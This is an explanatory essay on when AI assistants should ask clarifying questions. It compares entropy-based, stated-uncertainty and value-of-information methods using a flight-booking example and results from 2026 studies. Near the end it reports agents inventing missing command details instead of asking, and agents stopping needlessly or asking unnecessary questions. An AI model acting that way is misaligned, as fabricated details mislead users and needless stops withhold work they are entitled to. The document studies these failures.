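Assistants can also ask users to clarify a request. Suppose that on Wednesday 9 December, a user writes "book me a flight to London on Friday". They could mean the 11th or the 18th, and any of several London airports. Token entropy may not indicate that the assistant should ask.

### Token entropy and the flight request

Suppose an assistant books flights by writing a command with a date and an airport code. Half the people who send a particular request mean the 11th and half mean the 18th, and each of five airports is equally likely for either date. The ten possible intentions are then equally likely, so their entropy is ln 10, or 2.30 nats. But a model that usually picks the nearest Friday might put 0.99 of its probability on "11" when it writes the date.

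Suppose a user writes "book me the 9.40 to Heathrow on Friday 11 December". The request is clear, but the assistant could begin its reply with "Sure", "Done", "Booked" or "I've", each with a probability of 0.25.

| Request | Next token | Token entropy | Entropy over intentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| London on Friday | date in the booking command | 0.06 nats | 2.30 nats |
| The 9.40 to Heathrow on 11 December | first word of the reply | 1.39 nats | 0 |

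With a threshold of 1 nat, the assistant would ask about the clear request and book the ambiguous one without asking. Checking entropy only at the date and the airport would prevent the unnecessary question, but the assistant would still pick the wrong Friday for half of these users.

Real models can assign this much probability to a doubtful choice. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studies a puzzle in which a person sees a target pattern and tells an AI model which of 24 pieces to place. Only the model can see the pieces. It writes a command containing a piece number, much as the flight assistant writes a date. GPT-4.1 gave its chosen piece an average probability of 0.97 but chose the right piece only 53 per cent of the time.

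Kellogg's *Entrapix* describes a modified version of Ollama, a program for running open models on one's own computer. The modified version stops the model when token entropy and *varentropy* are both high, so that an app can ask the user what they meant. Varentropy is the variance of −ln p over the possible tokens, which is zero when all the options are equally likely. A model split evenly between two dates, the 11th and the 18th, would therefore never trigger a stop. In Kellogg's demonstration, the model stopped after "However," in an answer about black holes, where many continuations would have been acceptable. Kellogg doesn't report how often such stops were useful.

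### What each kind of signal needs

An assistant can instead estimate entropy over the user's possible intentions, state its uncertainty in words, or work out how much the user's answer would help.

| Basis for asking | What it needs | Result for the flight request |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | next-token probabilities from one run | low if the model assumes the nearest Friday |
| Entropy over intentions | a list of possible intentions and their probabilities | high if the list includes both Fridays |
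| Uncertainty in words | a prompt that requests it | high if the model notices that the date is open |
| Expected gain | intentions, likely replies, and usually the costs of questions and mistakes | depends on how much a wrong booking matters |

Token entropy is the only one of these methods that requires the model's token probabilities, which many commercial interfaces don't provide. Poelitz and colleagues could get probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens from GPT-4.1, and none from GPT-5 or GPT-5.5. The other methods can work with text alone, but estimating intentions or expected gain usually requires running a model several more times.

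### Entropy over possible intentions

Users don't list everything they might have meant, so *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) uses disagreement between models instead. It has five different language models answer the same request and computes the semantic entropy of their answers. It takes an entropy of at least 0.45 as a sign that the request needs clarification.

With five answers, the lowest possible entropy above zero is 0.50 nats, which occurs when four models agree and one doesn't. A threshold of 0.45 nats therefore means asking whenever any model disagrees, and a threshold of 0.1 would do the same.

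If all five models book the 11th, the entropy is zero and the method misses the ambiguity. Yang and colleagues therefore have another model judge whether the request is complete. If its judgement conflicts with the entropy, a further model decides between them.

Running all these models for every request would be slow, so Yang and colleagues used the results to train a single model with 8 billion parameters. The table shows how accurately this model judged whether a request needed clarification after supervised training on different labels. ClariLM contains synthetic requests, IN3 vague tasks, and CLAMBER general questions.

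| Source of training labels | ClariLM | IN3 | CLAMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy only | 74.6% | 79.6% | 48.6% |
| Judgement of completeness only | 73.4% | 76.9% | 51.4% |
| Both, with conflicts resolved | 79.6% | 85.2% | 62.0% |

On CLAMBER, the model trained only on entropy labels did worse than all seven untrained models tested, which scored between 53 and 62 per cent. Disagreement between models helps here mainly when combined with a direct check for missing details. Even after further reinforcement learning, accuracy on CLAMBER was only 65.2 per cent.

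### Uncertainty stated in words

A model can also report its uncertainty as a number, but a single number can hide an unclear request. The flight assistant may be confident that its booking command will work even though the user hasn't specified a date. Matsnev therefore has agents report both their confidence in an action and how incomplete the request is before each action. The incompleteness score ranges from 0 (everything is specified) to 1 (critical details are missing). The agent asks for clarification when this score is at least 0.5, the value assigned when at least one detail is unspecified.

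Matsnev tested this with five models in a simulated online shop and a simulated household, after removing details from half of the tasks. When an agent asked for clarification, the program revealed the whole original request. This is a very generous simulation of a user, since even a badly chosen question would get a complete answer.

The results use F1, which is high only if most questions are necessary and most incomplete requests lead to a question. Separating the two kinds of doubt gave an average F1 of 0.68 in the household, 73 per cent higher than with a single confidence score, and 0.46 in the shop. Because half the requests were incomplete, an agent that always asked would get an F1 of 0.67, slightly below the household average and well above the shop average, though it would also interrupt every user.

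GPT-5.1 asked about only 10.5 per cent of the incomplete shopping requests. This may be partly because a request for a shirt still looks ordinary after someone removes "black" or "leather" from it.

Stated uncertainty also needs a different threshold for each model. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 improved DeepSeek-v3.2-exp's F1 in the household from 0.72 to 0.88, but reduced GPT-5.1's from 0.64 to 0.07.

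Across all tasks and models, agents averaged a success rate of 28.6 per cent with a single confidence score and 27.0 per cent with Matsnev's method. He attributes the drop to agents reasoning about whether the request was clear instead of about the task. With about 2,500 runs per method, a difference this small could also be due to chance.

Differences in run length can also make an agent's confidence look more predictive than it is. Combining an agent's confidence over all the steps of a household task predicted success with an AUROC of 0.90. Replacing the confidence values with random numbers gave 0.94, because failed runs tended to be longer and the combined score depended on length.

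### Information gain and the value of an answer

An assistant that can ask only one question about the flight must choose between the date and the airport. Learning the airport would remove 1.61 nats (ln 5) of entropy over intentions, while learning the date would remove only 0.69. A method that maximises *information gain*, the expected reduction in entropy, would ask about the airport.

But suppose a ticket for the wrong Friday means a loss of 100 for the user, and a ticket to the wrong airport means a loss of 10. Guessing the date then has an expected loss of 50, while guessing the airport, with a 0.8 chance of being wrong, has an expected loss of 8. Asking about the date is worth far more than asking about the airport, and if each question itself counts as a loss of 10, only the date is worth asking about. Value of information takes these losses into account.

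Information gain can still be useful for training. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a separate model, called a clarifier, to decide when an agent should ask a question and what it should ask. In training, the clarifier's reward is

average ln p(goal | conversation, question, answer) − average ln p(goal | conversation)

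where each average is over the tokens of the user's true goal. Suppose the goal is "fly to Gatwick on Friday 18 December". If a question and its answer raise the average from −1.2 to −0.8, the reward is 0.4. Not asking gives zero, and a question that leads the model away from the goal gives a negative reward. The calculation uses the clarifier's own token probabilities, so the agent it helps can be a commercial model that hides them.

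A language model played the user. During training, it revealed details only in response to specific, relevant questions, because otherwise the clarifier could have earned rewards by asking vague ones. Deng and colleagues trained the clarifier on retail customer service and tested it on new retail tasks and on airline tasks. These are averages over five agents:

| Clarifier | Retail success | Airline success | Questions per task |
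|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8% | 24.5% | 0 |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 21.9% | 24.0% | 2.6 |
| Trained model with 1.7 billion parameters | 24.2% | 29.9% | 1.2 |

The trained clarifier asked fewer questions than the much larger untrained model and got better results. There were only 50 airline tasks, so the improvement there amounts to fewer than three tasks per agent, but success rose for all five agents in both settings.

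These agents failed mainly for reasons other than missing information, so clarification can do little to help them. When the Qwen3-8B agent got the user's full request at the start, its average success rate rose only from 15.4 to 18.0 per cent.

The choice of reward affected how well the agent did. Deng and colleagues also trained a clarifier using a language model's judgement of its questions as the reward. With this clarifier, the Qwen3-8B agent's success rate on airline tasks was 8.0 per cent, compared with 14.3 per cent without a clarifier and 17.3 per cent with the one trained on information gain.

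Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared value of information with an entropy threshold. Their assistant listed several things the user might mean, gave each a weight, and simulated the user's replies to estimate the value of each question. The entropy-threshold version used the same list but kept asking until entropy had fallen by a set fraction of its maximum.

On ambiguous factual questions, with GPT-5.4-mini as the model, the entropy threshold and a method based on information gain both gave nearly as many correct answers as the method they were compared with, but they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions. The extra questions reduced uncertainty but made little difference to the answers.

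In a second test, an assistant prepared meals for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. An assistant using value of information satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of these preferences, about six percentage points more than one that always asked. A model trained for the task satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions.

Language models or programs again simulated the users. In the first test, people checked a sample of 89 of the simulated users' decisions to accept or reject answers, and agreed with 72. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues list tests with real users as an important next step.

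For programming tasks, *CONTRA* (2026) tests whether a clarifying question matters by generating programs for several possible answers and running them. It keeps the question only if the programs behave differently. A flight assistant could likewise skip a question about cabin class if only economy seats were available. With a limit of five questions, *CONTRA* had the highest F1 for all four coding agents in the comparison.

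### When belief entropy misses the error

Poelitz and colleagues also had models state a probability for each puzzle piece, then computed the entropy of these stated beliefs. This gives an entropy over intentions without access to token probabilities. For GPT-4.1, the stated beliefs were much better calibrated than the token probabilities, with an expected calibration error of 0.15 instead of 0.44. This made them easier to interpret, but they were no better at ranking right choices above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.648 compared with 0.644 for the token probabilities.

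Belief entropy rose from 1.29 to 2.77 nats as instructions went from very precise to vague, while the error rate rose from 0 to 77 per cent. Adding similar-looking pieces raised the error rate from 19 to 50 per cent but increased entropy only slightly, by no more than about 0.2 nats at each step. The models often switched from the right piece to a similar one with almost the same confidence.

The ambiguity between the two Fridays may have the same effect. "Friday" looks precise, unlike an obviously vague request to fly "sometime soon", and a model can put most of its probability on the wrong date, leaving entropy low.

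The models asked for clarification on 3.5 to 16.7 per cent of turns. They were more likely to hold off placing a piece when belief entropy was high, often asking a question instead. But on turns where they placed a piece, entropy separated right choices from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.66. Flagging placements with above-median entropy would flag 57 to 68 per cent of the wrong ones and 41 to 48 per cent of the right ones. Flagging half at random would flag 50 per cent of each.

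To see how warnings affect people, Poelitz and colleagues showed 210 participants recorded conversations from the puzzle and asked what they would do next. The recordings came from real people working with an AI model, but the participants couldn't reply to it. Each saw one version of the model's messages:

| Message | Wrong placements accepted | Right placements accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78% | 79% |
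| With a precise description of the piece | 57% | 79% |
| Description, plus doubt on about half of the wrong placements | 36% | 74% |
| Description, plus doubt when belief entropy exceeded 1.34 nats | 50% | 60% |

In the third version, the researchers used the correct answers to decide where to express doubt, which a real system couldn't do. When they used belief entropy instead, people also rejected many correct placements. But belief entropy had an AUROC of 0.5 on the turns in this study, so it placed the doubt almost at random. The result shows the harm of an uninformative warning, and a better entropy signal might do less damage.

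Describing the piece reduced acceptance of wrong placements by 21 percentage points and needed no uncertainty signal. A flight assistant could similarly write "I'm about to book Friday 11 December to Heathrow" and wait for confirmation.

### How people decide whether to ask

Participants in Tsvilodub and colleagues' bartender scenario could list every drink, mention only one kind, or ask what the customer wanted. The researchers explain these choices with *expected regret*, which is how much worse the best available action is, on average, than what someone with full information would do.

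Let ε be the probability that the customer wants the less likely kind of drink, and δ the cost of listing everything. Mentioning only the likelier kind has an expected regret of ε, and listing everything has a regret of δ. The best action therefore has an expected regret equal to the smaller of the two. The model turns this regret, R, into a probability of asking:

P(ask) = 1 / (1 + e^(−3.6(R − 0.18)))

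Using the average values that the researchers fitted to the data gives these results:

| Situation | ε | δ | Regret | Probability of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight drinks, preference unknown | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 62% |
| Eight drinks, preference nearly certain | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 49% |
| Four drinks, preference unknown | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 44% |
| Four drinks, preference nearly certain | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 44% |

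These predictions match the participants' choices to ask, although the model predicted their other answers less well.

By the same reasoning, an assistant that is only searching for flights doesn't need to ask which Friday the user means, because it can list flights for both. It does need to ask before booking, because it can't sensibly buy a ticket for every date the user might mean.

The experiment with unclear instructions, such as getting a pot from one of several cabinets, gives weaker evidence that the effect of uncertainty depends on how serious a mistake would be. Some uncertainty raised people's ratings of how likely they were to ask by similar amounts whether a mistake would be serious (21 points) or minor (19 points). People's willingness to act without asking fell by about 26 points when the instruction became unclear and by another 8 when there were more possibilities.

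### How often deployed agents ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on 500,000 real sessions of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also asked more often than users interrupted it. On the most complex tasks, it asked in 16.4 per cent of turns and users interrupted in 7.1 per cent, according to a summary by the software company Cosmic.

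Claude itself classified the reasons for stopping:

| Reason the agent stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only about one in eight stops was for an ambiguity like the one about Friday. When an agent needs a password, its next-token predictions may still have low entropy, so many of these stops would be hard to trigger with entropy.

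Anthropic trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous, and suggests that Claude's asking more often on complex tasks reflects some awareness of its own uncertainty. The company also cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect how often it asks. Claude also seems to ask too little sometimes. In 32 per cent of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, some of which Claude might have obtained earlier by asking. The data comes from one company and mostly concerns software, where an agent can check much of its work by running it.

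### Asking too little and asking too much

In controlled tests, models more often ask too few questions. In *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), nearly all models asked fewer questions than ambiguous programming tasks required. Letting models think before answering improved their programs but didn't make them ask more. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when its reasoning effort was set above "low". Longer reasoning apparently helps a model carry out its interpretation of a request more than it helps the model question that interpretation.

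*AgentAbstain* (2026) describes earlier research in which agents tended to invent missing details for software commands instead of asking for them. A flight assistant that did this could book the 11th without asking the user for the date. The paper also cites a test in which ten models asked too few questions, especially as conversations got longer.

Other models ask too many questions. *LHAW* (2026) gave agents incomplete instructions for long tasks, let them question a simulated user, and used a language model to judge their questions. Among runs with questions, the judge found that GPT-5.2 asked too many in 38 per cent of its runs and that Gemini models asked too few in 31 per cent of theirs. Across all models, it found too few questions in 26 per cent of runs with questions, and in 48 per cent of those that failed. The failures may have influenced the judge, but the pattern is also consistent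 with missing answers causing some of them.

The number of questions is a poor measure of how well an agent clarifies a request. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more questions than other models in *ClarifyCodeBench*, but many of them missed the important ambiguities. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which also used simulated users, found that performance on software tasks often levelled off or fell as agents asked more. When Deng and colleagues varied the maximum number of questions, success peaked at a moderate limit. They suggest that irrelevant exchanges distracted the agent.

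Even specific questions don't guarantee success. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, GPT-5.2 asked questions, such as whether to use financial-year or calendar-year data, in 52 of 100 sessions of office work. It succeeded in only 3 per cent of sessions, while Claude asked far less often and in broader terms, and succeeded in 11 per cent. The models also differ in how well they do the work itself, so the comparison doesn't show whether GPT-5.2's questions helped. Blocking questions in a random half of each model's sessions would test this directly.
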